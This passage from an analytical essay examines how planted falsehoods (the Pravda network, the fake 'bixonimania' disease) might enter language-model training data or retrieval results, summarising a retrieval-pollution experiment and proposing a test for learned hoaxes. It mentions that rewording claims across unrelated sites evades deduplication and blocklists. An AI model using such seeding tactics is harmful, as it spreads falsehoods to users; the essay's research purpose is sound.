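A seeded page can later enter a training corpus without further effort from its author. In the Pravda case, researchers have found pages in Common Crawl's archive but have not shown that a developer kept them or that a model learned from them. The fake bixonimania studies have disappeared from the preprint server, but crawlers had plenty of time to copy them first.

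Planted claims can also reach a model through other people's pages. The *Cureus* paper put the invented disease on a site that a quality filter would probably keep. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) found 919 websites outside the Pravda network, including large news outlets, that linked to its articles between July 2024 and July 2025. Among 303 of these in English, 81% treated the linked article as credible, and only 3% explained that it came from a Russian-aligned operation. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles in several languages cited the network's domains as sources.

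A page that links to a false claim adds that claim to a training corpus only if it repeats the claim in its own text, because text extraction may drop the link's address and the model never visits it. Links do matter for retrieval, since search engines treat them as a sign of trust, even when the author links to an article to refute it.

If a claim appears on $m$ pages and each has a chance $p$ of entering a corpus, the chance that at least one gets in is

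$$1 - (1 - p)^m,$$

provided that the pages' fates are independent. With an invented $p$ of 1%, one page has a 1% chance, while 100 pages have a 63% chance between them. In practice the fates are not independent, because deduplication and blocklists can remove many similar pages together. Spreading a claim to unrelated websites in different words helps precisely because it avoids this. Getting one page in is still far from enough to change what a model says about a familiar subject.

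AI answers could create more pages that repeat a false claim. Someone could ask a chatbot about bixonimania and publish the answer as a health article, which another service might then retrieve or another developer might train on. Without the original's mention of the Galactic Triad, the article may look more credible. Lily Ray suspected a similar loop when Perplexity described a nonexistent Google update to her, but she did not trace it from page to page.

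Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated the retrieval half of such a loop. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten web pages through Google and then added AI-written pages one at a time, up to 20. In one version, a small language model combined the existing pages into new articles optimised for search. In the other, the model wrote articles from scratch and then replaced correct facts with plausible wrong ones. A ranking program chose the top ten pages, and another model wrote an answer from them.

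| With 20 AI-written pages and 10 original ones | Share of the top ten written by AI | Share of cited pages written by AI | Correct answers (68% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised articles, ranking by matching words | 81% | 87% | 68% |
| Optimised articles, ranking by a language model | 80% | 82% | 70% |
| Falsified articles, ranking by matching words | 19% | 0.5% | 66% |
| Falsified articles, ranking by a language model | 0.1% | 0% | 68% |

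The optimised articles made up 67% of the pages but about 80% of the top ten, which supports the idea that rewritten pages can crowd out their own sources. The experiment gives little support to the idea that falsehoods multiply this way, because the optimised articles were more often correct than their sources (67% against 52%) and the answering model hardly ever cited the falsified ones. However, the articles for every question had ten genuine pages to compete with, while bixonimania had none. Yu and colleagues also didn't train a model on the new pages, so their results concern what a search returns, not what a later model learns.

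Some writers say that what a chatbot takes in passes automatically into training. Anika Collier Navaroli's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (Columbia Journalism Review, October 2026) discusses a website that posed as a US think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days. She reports that an advertising firm created the site and that the Israeli government paid for the work through subcontracts. She writes that once a chatbot has taken in such material, the company keeps it forever and it becomes part of the training data, where its source disappears.

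A page that a chatbot retrieves can affect the model's weights only if the developer also collects the page for training or trains on stored conversations that quote it. It is unknown whether this has happened to the think tank's reports.

Researchers could still test whether the seeded text about bixonimania changed a model's weights. They would need one model whose training data end before 2024 and another whose data end in 2025, before the press covered the hoax widely. With search off, they could describe the symptoms to both models and see whether either names the disease. They could then ask about bixonimania by name, along with several invented diseases that nobody has published. If only the later model linked bixonimania to screens and eye-rubbing, and it didn't link the unpublished names to them, it very probably learned the hoax in training. Models with more recent data are less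 suitable because they may know the name from articles that call the disease a fake.
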